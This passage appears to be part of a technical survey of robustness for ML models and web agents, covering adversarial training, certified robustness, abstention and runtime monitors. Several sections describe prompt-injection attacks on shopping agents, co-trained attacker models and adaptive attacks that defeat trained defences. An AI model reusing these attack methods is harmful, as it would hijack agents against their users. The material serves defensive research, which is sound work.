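The worst-case score rises to 0.65 and the loss falls to 0.35. The model now gives more weight to the label and slightly less to the colour, because the attacker can remove all of the colour's evidence but only part of the label's. The update moves the model away from what Ilyas and colleagues call a useful but non-robust feature.

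Step 5 treats the altered picture as fixed, although the worst change depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions and exact maxima. Neural networks meet neither condition, but in the experiments the loss under attack still fell steadily. Other gradient-based methods also seem unlikely to improve on the search in steps 2 to 4. When Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, the final losses were all close together.

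A weaker search for altered inputs can ruin the training. When the researchers used one large step instead of several small ones, the model learned to resist that attack but had no resistance to the multi-step one.

### What adversarial training costs

Each of the attack's seven steps needs about as much computation as an ordinary weight update, so training takes roughly eight times as long. Training against the strong attack also requires a larger network. Small networks trained this way gave the same answer for every picture, even though they could learn the task from unaltered pictures.

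An adversarially trained model also loses accuracy on unaltered inputs. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' large network scored 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Under a 20-step attack, the adversarially trained network scored 45.8%. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes the loss on unaltered inputs as a common trade-off. Public leaderboards are a poor way to measure this loss because, as *VanillaBench* (2026) points out, their robust and ordinary models often have different architectures.

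Models have improved since 2017, but slowly. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a model by Bartoldson and colleagues as first on RobustBench, the standard leaderboard, for CIFAR-10 with the same limit of 8. They reported in 2024 that it was 74% accurate under attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) gives a score of 70.69% for a 2023 model in fifth place. The leading model therefore still fails on about one in four attacked pictures, even though CIFAR-10 has small pictures and only ten classes.

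Protection also weakens outside the set $A(x)$ used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained a model to recognize handwritten digits despite adversarial changes of up to 30% of the brightness range, and its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attacker exceeded that limit. *Auto-ART* found that testing several kinds of change exposes failures that testing only one kind misses. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to adversarial changes mostly didn't carry over to natural shifts.

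### Looking for features that hold everywhere

Developers often can't list in advance the changes a model will face. Methods for *domain generalisation* were meant to handle this by training a model on data from several sources, called domains, and favouring features that predict the answer equally well in all of them. If some of the training photographs show cows on beaches, a model that relies on grass to recognise cows will do badly on those, and the method should steer it towards the shape of the animal. A feature that works in every training domain might then also work in a new one, even if the developer didn't anticipate how it would differ.

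Invariant risk minimisation is a training method in which a model learns an internal representation on which the same final classifier works best in every domain. Another method, DANN, trains the representation so that a second network can't predict which domain an input came from.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of these methods with ordinary training on the pooled data. The experiments used seven image collections, leaving one domain at a time out of training and testing on it. Every method used the same network designs and had the same number of tries at choosing its settings. This required training 45,900 networks in all. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy. CORAL, the best of the eight methods, averaged 67.2%, while DANN averaged 66.4% and invariant risk minimisation 66.0%.

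Ordinary training also beat every published result the researchers knew of, probably because they used larger networks, more varied versions of each picture and careful tuning. Some of the gains reported for earlier methods may therefore have come from comparing them with a weak baseline.

On one dataset, in which the colour of a digit is a misleading clue, the results depended heavily on how the researchers chose the settings. When they chose them using labelled examples from the hidden domain, invariant risk minimisation scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. When they used only the training domains, both scored about 52%. Invariant risk minimisation could find the stable feature, but only with labelled examples that a developer facing an unknown change doesn't have.

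Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't rule out that some method could beat ordinary training, but later evidence has mostly been consistent with their results. For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) collected shifts from real applications, such as scans from new hospitals, and the methods they tried generally did no better than ordinary training.

### Training on several designs of a website

The direct alternative is to show the agent more kinds of page. Recordings are the obstacle, because a list of clicks made on one design is useless on another where the buttons have moved. Ishmam and Marino got around this by recording plans instead:

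1. A language model drafts a plan from the task and its answer.
2. A person tries the plan on one design, corrects it, adds checkpoints and keeps out anything specific to that design.
3. A stronger "teacher" agent carries out the plan on all six designs, with no further human help.
4. A judge discards failed runs, which left 757 of 768.
5. The smaller agent learns to reproduce everything the teacher wrote, including its reasoning, plan and notes as well as its actions.

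This raised the success rate of Qwen-3 4B from 20.4% to 37.7% and of Llama-3.1 8B from 0.7% to 27.0%. Without step 5, Qwen-3 4B learned only the actions from the same six designs and scored 18.5%, slightly worse than with no training.

Those scores come from designs the agents had trained on. For a harder test, the researchers held back the sixth design:

| Success on the sixth design | No training | Trained on the first design | Trained on the first five |
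|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 23.0% | 12.9% | 29.7% |
| Qwen-3 4B Thinking | 29.5% | 13.3% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.8% | 11.7% | 26.2% |

Training on five designs worked far better than training on one for all three models, although the Thinking model still did slightly worse than it did with no training. Five designs also supply about five times as many runs, which may explain some of the gain. Agents that trained on the sixth design and then on the first got worse at the sixth, so a developer who adds a new design should keep training on the old ones too.

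### Websites built by an adversary

Ishmam and Marino built their designs by hand, while Gur, Jaques and colleagues trained a model to build theirs in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021). The model assembled sites from 40 components, such as text boxes, menus and product carousels. Twenty-six of these added something to the user's task, such as a departure date to fill in, and the rest were mostly distractions.

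If the builder earned a reward whenever the agent failed, it would soon build impossible sites, from which the agent learns nothing. Gur and colleagues instead trained two agents, A and P, on every site and rewarded the builder for the *regret*:

$$\text{regret}=\max(R_A,R_P)-\tfrac12(R_A+R_P)$$

where $R_A$ and $R_P$ are the agents' rewards. Suppose success earns 1 and failure −1. If both agents fail, the regret is −1 − (−1) = 0, and if both succeed it is 1 − 1 = 0. If only one succeeds, it is 1 − 0 = 1. The builder therefore profits from sites that are possible but not yet easy, and as the agents improve it has to make harder ones.

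Early in training, both agents fail nearly every task, and the regret gives the builder little guidance. The researchers therefore added a second term to the builder's objective, which rewards it for using fewer components while the better agent is doing badly and more once that agent starts to succeed.

The agents were tested on sites they had never seen for logging in, entering an address, paying, booking a flight and shopping, each at four levels of difficulty. Agents trained with both terms succeeded more than 80% of the time at the easiest level. They outperformed agents trained on randomly assembled sites and those trained on a fixed schedule of increasing difficulty. In this setting, the agents learned nothing with an earlier version of the regret, which gave the two of them fixed roles.

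The test sites used the same components as the training sites, so the results don't show that the agents could handle a real online shop. The agents also had an easier job than today's agents, since they only had to match given values to boxes, not compose text. The builder made the sites difficult but not deceptive, and no component contained instructions for the agent to abandon its task.

### Training the attacker and the agent together

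In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) added deception to the training of a 4-billion-parameter agent. They trained it alongside a model that writes tasks and an attacker model that writes injections. All three worked in a simulator, a language model that predicts what page would follow each action, so the attacker could alter any page without anyone building a site.

In the first stage there are no attacks. The task writer earns most for tasks that the agent solves about half the time, and nothing for tasks it always or never solves. In the second stage:

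1. The agent attempts each task several times on clean pages, and a separate model judges the runs.
2. The attacker chooses an injection and the step at which it should appear.
3. The simulator replays the clean runs up to that step, adds the injection and lets the agent continue.
4. The attacker earns a reward only if the injection really appeared and a run that had succeeded now fails.
5. The agent trains on the new attacks, attacks from earlier rounds and clean tasks.

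Step 4 avoids crediting the attacker with mistakes the agent would have made anyway. The clean tasks in step 5 matter because an agent can't protect itself by ignoring the page, which also contains the prices and buttons it needs.

| Tasks completed | Before training | After the first stage | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, no attack | 74.9% | 79.3% | 81.3% |
| Simulator, attackers from the training | 48.1% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
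| Simulator, Kimi-K3 as the attacker | 23.0% | – | 30.7% |
| Real browser, no attack | 25.6% | 44.4% | – |

Two-thirds of the gain against the training attackers came in the first stage, before the agent had seen any injections. An agent that is better at its task seems harder to distract. But attack training also worked without the first stage. An agent that skipped that stage finished only 0.4 points lower under attack than one trained in both stages, though 4.7 points lower on clean pages.

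Kimi-K3, a much more capable model, was not used in training, so the gain against it suggests that the agent learned to withstand more than the particular attacks it was trained on. The agent still failed more than two-thirds of those tasks, even though Kimi-K3 could inject only once per run. The improvement under attack has also been shown only in the simulator, where it was scored by a judge that can accept wrong answers. The simulator sometimes dropped an injection, and it may sometimes have removed a control the task needed. Hashmi and colleagues counted completed tasks and did not measure how often the attacker got the agent to do something harmful.

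Other projects use the same loop and differ mainly in how they keep the attacker varied. In *CoER* (2026), the attacker first learns from successful attacks written by stronger models, because an untrained one would succeed too rarely to get useful feedback. The attacker and agent then train against both past and current opponents. In *CoDeL* (2026), the attacker uses tree search to explore possible injections, and the agent trains on matching cases with the injection removed. OpenAI's GPT-Red also trained against defenders that were learning at the same time.

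### Teaching a model to treat page content as data

Most injections work because the model mistakes a sentence on the page for an instruction. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) trains models to follow instructions only in one marked section of the input. The program around the model puts the trusted request in that section and outside content in another.

The training data need no human labels. Take an ordinary example whose request is to write a Python function and whose data describe the task, testing whether a number is prime. Copy a question from another example, such as whether dinosaurs exist, and paste it at the end of the data. The preferred answer, $y_w$, is the Python function. The rejected answer, $y_l$, is that dinosaurs are extinct. Let $x$ be the input with the pasted question, and let $g(y)$ measure how much more likely an answer $y$ has become since training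 began:

$$g(y)=\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ those of the original model. Training then minimises the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w)-g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to these changes.

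An earlier method, StruQ, only made the preferred answer more likely, which does little to suppress the rejected one because a language model has so many possible answers. The strongest optimised attacks tested succeeded in 27% of cases against Mistral-7B trained with StruQ and 1% with SecAlign. For Llama-3-8B, the rates were 45% and 8%. Neither SecAlign model got worse on a test of general usefulness. These attacks covered only a narrow case, in which the attacker always tried to make the model print one short phrase and the model was not acting as an agent.

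The same research group found a serious flaw in SecAlign when it applied the method to larger models and agent tasks. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, report that on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using tasks, SecAlign reduced a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's completion rate from 60% to 6%. SecAlign's training examples always put the injection at the end, so the model learned the shortcut of ignoring whatever instruction came last. In an agent's input, the last instruction can be the user's request, in which case the model gave no response.

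Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injections at the start of the data instead. It also uses the model's own answers to the clean request and to the injected one as $y_w$ and $y_l$, so that training doesn't push the model towards another model's style.

| Llama-3.3-70B | No defence | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
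| Web tasks completed (WASP) | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| Web attacks that reached their full goal (WASP) | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Optimised attacks that succeeded (text tasks) | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

Only this model improved sharply, from 59.8% to 84.5%, and it had often failed to make a usable tool call before the training. The other models tested stayed within about two points of their original scores.

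The last row shows the main weakness. Both methods train on attacks fixed in advance, so they skip the inner maximum, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attack beat Meta-SecAlign almost every time. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) restores the maximum. For each training example, one language model proposes eight injections per round, the current model responds, and another language model scores how well each injection worked. After 30 rounds, or 240 injections, the current model trains on the highest-scoring one.

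SecPO changes SecAlign's loss, which compares the model with the original model's response to the injected input. The original model often followed the injection, so a modest improvement is enough for a low loss. SecPO instead compares the model with the original model's response to the same input without the injection, where the attacker's answer was already very unlikely. To reach the same loss, the model must therefore make that answer much less likely.

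Three adaptive attacks not used in training succeeded against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 10.5% of the time on average, compared with 89.6% against Meta-SecAlign. The training took 18 hours on 16 high-end H200 chips. The researchers saved the injections from that training and used them to train a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in seven hours on eight chips. With 800 attempts per case on AgentDojo, an adaptive attacker succeeded against the Qwen model in 8.8% of cases, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. The 8.8% is seven cases out of 80, so the true rate could plausibly be between 4% and 17%. The Qwen model completed as many ordinary tasks as before training.

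These are the best results so far for training of this kind, but they depend on the surrounding program correctly marking which text is trusted. Injections close to the user's own task still succeed more often than others. On another benchmark of agent tasks, they succeeded against SecPO's Qwen model in 12.3% of cases, compared with 7.6% for all attacks. The training also doesn't address slanted wording or redesigned pages.

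### Retraining after attackers respond

Attackers and sellers will study a retrained agent and change their pages again, so the developer has to retrain on pages that the last version helped to produce. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this cycle settles down. If $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$, each round of retraining picks

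$$\theta_{k+1}=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_k)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

A *stable point* is a model that retraining leaves unchanged. If $\epsilon L/\gamma$ is below 1, each round of retraining reduces the distance to the stable point to at most $\epsilon L/\gamma$ times its previous value. The sensitivity $\epsilon$ is the furthest the data can move per unit change in the parameters. The smoothness $L$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change, and the strong convexity $\gamma$ is the loss's minimum upward curvature in any direction.

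Suppose a shopping agent stores one number, $\theta$, as its estimate of how many reviews a good kettle typically has. Each month the developer resets $\theta$ to the current average by minimising the mean of $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$, where $z$ is a kettle's number of reviews. For this loss, $L$ and $\gamma$ are both 1. Kettles would average 40 reviews if sellers bought none, but sellers buy another $0.5\,\theta$ reviews per kettle, so the average is $40+0.5\,\theta$ and $\epsilon$ is 0.5. Starting from 40, $\theta$ goes to 60, 70 and 75 and settles at 80, with the remaining distance halving each month. If sellers bought $1.2\,\theta$ reviews per kettle, $\epsilon$ would be 1.2 and $\theta$ would go from 40 to 88, 146 and 215 and keep growing.

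A stable point isn't necessarily a good one. At 80, half of the reviews are fake.

Neural networks don't meet these conditions. Strong convexity allows only one best set of weights, but swapping two internal units of a network, along with their connections, gives different weights with exactly the same outputs. The attacker's response can also change abruptly, because a slight change in the weights may make one injection fail and lead the attacker to switch to a completely different text, so a small $\epsilon$ may not exist. Retraining may still settle, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

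Experiments are therefore needed to show whether retraining helps a web agent. KataGo still lost to new attackers after nine rounds of retraining. Hashmi and colleagues' agent did slightly worse after its first round of attack training, both on clean pages and against the training attackers, but improved over the next two rounds. Against Kimi-K3, nearly all of the gain came in the first round, and the next two added about one point.

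## Proving limits on error and letting the model abstain

An attack test shows only how a model handles the attacks that were tried. A proof can cover every change in a stated set, including changes nobody has thought of, as long as its assumptions hold. Some proofs limit how much an input may be changed. Others allow any input but let the model *abstain*, which means declining to answer and passing the case to a person or a safer procedure.

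### The worst distribution within a distance

*Distributionally robust optimisation* trains a model for the worst distribution within a chosen distance $\rho$ of the training distribution $P_0$:

$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[\ell(\theta;z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is an input together with its correct answer, and $c(z,z_0)$ is the cost of turning $z_0$ into $z$. The *Wasserstein distance* $W_c$ between two distributions is the lowest average cost of turning one into the other. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) mostly uses the squared distance between inputs as the cost. The cost is infinite if the correct answer changes, so the guarantee covers only covariate shift.

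Because $\rho$ limits the average squared distance that pages move, an attacker can change some pages much more than others. Moving every page by 0.1 gives an average of 0.01, and so does moving one page in 100 by 1 and leaving the rest alone. The worst-case distribution can also contain inputs that never occurred in training, which importance weighting can't handle.

Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large network, so Sinha and colleagues charge the attacker a price $\gamma$ per unit of cost:

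$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\sup_z\big[\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big]$$

By this definition, the loss on any altered input $z$ is at most $\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)+\gamma\,c(z,z_0)$. Averaging over all inputs gives a limit on the expected loss under every distribution within $\rho$:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\le\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma]+\gamma\rho$$

If the average of $\phi_\gamma$ is 0.08, $\gamma$ is 2 and $\rho$ is 0.05, the expected loss can't exceed 0.18, apart from sampling error.

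To use this limit, the developer has to find the worst $z$ for each example. That is easy if the loss is smooth and $\gamma$ is high, because the function being maximized then has a single peak. A high $\gamma$ corresponds to a small $\rho$, so Sinha and colleagues promise only small to moderate robustness. They also warn that their bounds may be too loose for security-critical uses. On handwritten digits, their method did at least as well as other adversarial training against imperceptible changes, but it did worse against large ones.

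For web pages, it is hard to choose $c$ and $\rho$ that give a useful guarantee. A dark theme changes nearly every pixel without changing which click is correct, while a one-line injection changes only a few pixels. Counting edited characters has the same problem, since a routine redesign can rewrite thousands of lines of HTML. A $\rho$ large enough to cover the redesign also covers pages with almost any text an attacker might write, which makes the bound useless.

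A developer can build part of the threat model into the cost by setting it to infinity for any change outside one region. This would confine a hostile reviewer to one review, but the reviewer can write any sentence in that review with about the same effort. The search for the worst $z$ also relies on small, continuous changes, which are possible for pixels but not for words.

### Smoothing with random noise

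*Randomised smoothing* gives a classifier a provable safe distance around each input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier $f$, add random noise to many copies of the input and return the most common label:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. No change shorter than the following radius can alter the answer:

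$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. With $\sigma=0.5$ and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the normal quantiles are 2.33 and −2.33, so $R$ is about 1.16.

The proof finds the classifier $f$ that a change $\delta$ would affect most, among those that label 99% of the noisy copies A. With two labels, this is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to $\delta$. Its share of copies labelled A falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-|\delta|/\sigma)$. A change of 1.16 reduces that share from 99% to 50%, the point beyond which the answer flips. Any other classifier that meets the 99% condition keeps at least as large a share. The radius equals the distance to the nearest error that Ford and colleagues calculated for a linear model, but here it is guaranteed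 for any network.

In practice, the developer estimates the probabilities by sampling, so the certificate holds with high confidence instead of certainty. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet picture. *Certified accuracy* is the share of pictures that the model labels correctly and for which no change within the radius can alter the label:

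| Radius | Certified accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy of the same model on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are much smaller than ordinary edits to a page. Suppose a new word on a screenshot turns 300 white pixels black. Each pixel has three colour values, so 900 values change by the full range, and the length of the change is $\sqrt{900}$, or 30, about 26 times the radius of 1.16. Cohen and colleagues calculate that certifying a radius of $4\sigma$ takes about 100,000 samples even if every sample agrees. With that many samples, a radius of 30 would need $\sigma$ of about 7.5, which is several times the difference between black and white and would make the page unreadable.

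A radius that large would be undesirable anyway, because it would also cover pages on which the kettle's price had changed from £24 to £84, and the agent's answer should change with the price.

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains that smoothing doesn't require Gaussian noise or continuous data. A developer could delete words at random and take a vote among the model's predictions. This might protect against an attacker who changes a few words, but a reviewer who can add a whole paragraph can change more than that.

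### Abstaining on arbitrary inputs

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) removed the limit on distance. Their test inputs may come from any distribution, or from an attacker who has seen the trained model. They assume that the correct answer to each input stays the same and that the true rule belongs to a known class of limited complexity. They measure complexity by the *VC dimension*, $d$, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For linear rules on nine features, $d$ is 10.

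The learner produces a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs on which it will answer. Its algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train $h$ on the labelled training examples.
2. Collect unlabelled test inputs.
3. Among the rules that agree with $h$ on every training example, find the one that disagrees with it on the most test inputs still in $S$.
4. Remove from $S$ every input on which the two disagree.
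5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no such rule disagrees with $h$ on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test inputs.

Each round removes more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test inputs, so there are fewer than $1/\epsilon$ rounds. When the algorithm stops, $h$ wrongly answers at most a share $\epsilon$ of the whole test set, which includes the rejected inputs. This is because the true rule agrees with $h$ on every training example, so if $h$ made more errors than this share, step 3 would have found the true rule and continued. Rejectron never rejects a training example, and with enough training examples it seldom rejects new inputs from the same source.

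With $n$ training examples and $n$ test inputs, both the error rate on test inputs and the rejection rate on ordinary inputs are at most about $\sqrt{d/n}$, ignoring logarithms, where $d$ is the VC dimension. At 99% confidence, with $d=10$ and $n$ equal to 10 million, the full formula limits the rejection rate to 1.2% and the error rate to 2.3%. With $n$ equal to 100,000, the limits are 10% and 20%. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions, so the formula gives no useful limit for a current web agent.

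The guarantee limits rejections only on ordinary inputs, because a model may be right to reject every input in a completely unfamiliar test set.

The learner needs to see the test inputs to know when to abstain. Suppose all scam offers have prices in one narrow, unknown range, and the training data contain only honest offers. The range could lie between any two neighbouring training prices, so a learner without test inputs would have to reject nearly every new price to be safe. If it can see that hundreds of test offers cost between £19.90 and £19.95, where the training data have none, it can reject offers in that gap and answer elsewhere.

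A model that can examine the test inputs can also detect an attacker who repeats a single mistake. Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on eight handwritten lower-case letters, then filled half of the test set with near-copies of one misread example of each letter. SelectiveNet, a leading method that decides what to reject without looking at the test set, misclassified the copies. A simplified version of Goldwasser and colleagues' method, which learned to tell training inputs from test inputs, kept both errors and unnecessary rejections low. SelectiveNet also did very well when capital letters replaced the copies, so its good results under a natural shift again didn't carry over to one chosen by an attacker.

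In this setting, the attacker chooses the test inputs before the learner chooses $S$. A service that scans a day's pages in a batch can work this way, but an agent in the middle of a purchase can't wait for thousands of similar pages.

The guarantee also weakens if no rule in the class is perfect. If the best rule errs on 2% of both training and test inputs, no method can guarantee that the rates of error and unnecessary rejection will both stay below 5%.

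### Accepting or rejecting a whole set of inputs

Rejectron repeatedly has to find the rule with the fewest errors on a dataset, which can be very slow even for simple classes of rules. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for faster algorithms by letting the learner reject an entire test set. If the learner accepts the test set, its error on that set must be low. It must accept if the test inputs come from the training distribution.

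One of their algorithms computes the average of each input feature and of products of up to $k$ features, and rejects the test set if any average differs too much from its training value. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training data and uses the polynomial's sign as its answer. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if the averages match, two polynomials that are close on the training data are also close on the test data. The method therefore works for rules that fit tightly between two simple polynomials, such as small decision trees.

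The test inputs can come from any distribution, but the training inputs must follow a simple known one, such as a Gaussian, which web pages do not. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that fast learning requires some assumption of this kind. Without one, rejecting whole sets is as hard as rejecting single inputs, and learning even linear rules quickly would require a fast solution to a long-standing open problem, which researchers believe does not exist. For linear rules, a learner can avoid this difficulty if it may request the correct answers to inputs of its choice before testing.

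Other recent work extends the classes that fast algorithms can handle:

- In *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025), Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave the first provably efficient algorithms for neural networks. Their fastest result covers networks with one hidden layer.
- Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, greatly sped up the rejection of single inputs for several classes of logical rules, again for simple training distributions.

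The Ben-David bound includes a term $\lambda$ that measures whether any one model suits both distributions, and no algorithm of this kind can remove it. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes a different term, the training error of the best model, but notes that the learner generally can't estimate $\lambda$ without labelled test examples. If the "Continue" button starts placing orders while the page looks the same, these methods can't detect the change.

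### Abstaining in a stream or during a task

An agent encounters pages one at a time, and its history may already include pages from an attacker. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) identifies this as the main difference from Goldwasser and colleagues' setting, which starts with clean training data and a large test set.

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, studied a stream in which an attacker may insert any number of inputs among ordinary ones. The learner pays for every mistake, but for an abstention only if the input was ordinary. If it knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, it makes at most

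$$\frac{d\,\ln(1+T)}{\ln(4/3)}$$

mistakes in $T$ rounds and, on average, no more than two unnecessary abstentions. For $d=10$ and a million rounds, that is about 480 mistakes, however many inputs the attacker inserts.

If the learner doesn't know that distribution, it can reduce mistakes only by accepting more unnecessary abstentions. Over $T$ rounds, for any $\alpha$ from 0 up to 1, it can keep mistakes to the order of $T^\alpha$ and unnecessary abstentions to the order of $d\,T^{1-\alpha}$. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $d=10$, a million rounds would produce roughly 1,000 mistakes and 10,000 unnecessary abstentions, ignoring constant factors. Blanchard and colleagues proved that no method can do better in general. Their methods match this limit when attackers choose their inputs in advance, but against adaptive attackers they come close only for certain classes, including linear rules.

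These results also require the learner to find out the correct answer, at least after every prediction, but a shopping agent seldom learns whether its last click was right.

In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) extended Rejectron to multi-step imitation learning. Their learner, SeqRejectron, receives an expert's runs in the familiar environment, including the actions taken, and recordings from the changed environment without actions. It selects several *validators*, which are policies that also fit the familiar runs, and stops as soon as one of them disagrees with its next action. For policies that act partly at random, it stops once the total disagreement exceeds a set limit.

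Goel and colleagues tested a practical approximation in five simulated environments, with the expert taking over whenever the learner stopped. Scores show how much of the gap between the plain imitator and the expert this closed:

| Changed environment | Gap closed | Ordinary runs stopped unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber, harder mode | 98% | 6.2% |
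| Freeway, harder mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders, harder mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Walking robot, motors at 40% strength | 51% | 1.6% |

Carefully chosen validators clearly beat a random committee of the same size only on the pendulum. When the researchers instead gave the walking robot a single shove at the start, the method closed none of the gap, because the later states looked like those in training. An injection in an ordinary-looking review could cause the same problem if every validator has learned to follow such instructions, because none would disagree.

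### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* makes a model return a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose an agent gives each button a probability of being the correct click, and the developer wants 90% coverage:

1. Take 99 labelled pages that the agent wasn't trained on.
2. Score each page as one minus the probability that the agent gave to the correct button, so that a high score means a bad prediction.
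3. Find the 90th smallest score, say 0.7.
4. On a new page, keep every button whose score would be at most 0.7, meaning those with a probability of at least 0.3.
5. If one button remains, click it. Otherwise, ask the user.

If the new page comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest score. This holds however bad the model is, but only as an average over pages. When only one button remains, it could be wrong more than 10% of the time.

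Covariate shift breaks the argument about ranks. Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, repaired it by giving each score a weight based on $w(x)$, the same ratio of deployment to training probability that importance weighting uses. The review *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) gives the weights for the $n$ calibration pages and the new page $x$:

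$$p_i=\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_j w(x_j)+w(x)},\qquad p_{n+1}=\frac{w(x)}{\sum_j w(x_j)+w(x)}$$

The method doesn't know the new page's score, so it treats that score as infinite.

In the earlier example, layout B went from 5% of pages to 50%, so each A page has a weight of about 0.53 and each B page a weight of 10. With 95 A pages and five B pages for calibration, the weights add up to 100. A new B page adds 10, so about 9% of the total weight is assigned to an infinite score. The agent can still reach 90% coverage, but for 95% it would have to keep every button and ask the user. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) explains that weighting reduces the effective number of calibration examples, which makes coverage less reliable. By the usual rule of thumb, the 100 calibration pages here are equivalent to about 19 unweighted pages.

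The guarantee requires a known ratio, which *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) calls the key assumption. A developer can estimate the ratio from unlabelled pages after a redesign, but not for pages that an attacker hasn't written yet. An attacker who can test pages on a copy of the agent could serve only pages where the correct button scores above the threshold. Coverage on those pages would be zero, although the calculated guarantee would still be 90%.

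### Forcing the model to abstain

Abstention prevents wrong answers but also gives attackers a way to deny service. A smoothed classifier abstains when no label is clearly ahead among the noisy copies of a picture. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, this happened 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can alter a picture so that the top labels are nearly tied, making the classifier abstain at a high rate, even within the radius where the classifier's true answer can't change.

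Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantee limits how many other pages an attacker can cause to be rejected. If an attacker alters 2% of the test inputs, the rejection rate exceeds the limit for ordinary inputs by at most two percentage points. A test that accepts or rejects whole sets lacks this protection, because a few extreme pages could shift an average and make it reject the entire set.

Even a small share of altered pages can stop many tasks. If each page had an independent 2% chance of making the agent abstain, 33% of 20-page tasks would stop at least once. The theory mostly leaves out this drawback. Blanchard and colleagues don't penalize abstaining on an attacker's input. Goel and colleagues assume that an expert can take over at any moment without penalty, and they note that a large shift could make their learner stop in nearly every run.

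Sellers could exploit an agent's ability to abstain. If one unreadable product photo makes the agent abandon a whole page of results, any seller on that page can block rivals' sales by posting such a photo. If the agent can instead skip a single listing, that seller loses only their own chance of a sale.

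## Detecting altered inputs while the system runs

An agent that can stop or ask for help still needs a signal that something is wrong. Developers can add a monitor, a program that checks pages as the agent reads them. Monitors do three different jobs, which need different methods:

| Job | What the monitor compares | Example of what it should notice |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution detection | One page with the training pages | A shop page in a layout the agent has never seen |
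| Shift testing | Many recent pages with many trusted ones | A redesign of the whole site |
| Injection detection | One page with known kinds of attack | A review that gives orders to shopping assistants |

### Scoring a single page

The simplest score for unfamiliarity uses probabilities that the model already computes. Suppose an agent gives each possible action $a$ on page $x$ a probability. Its *confidence* is the highest of them:

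$$s(x)=\max_a p(a\mid x)$$

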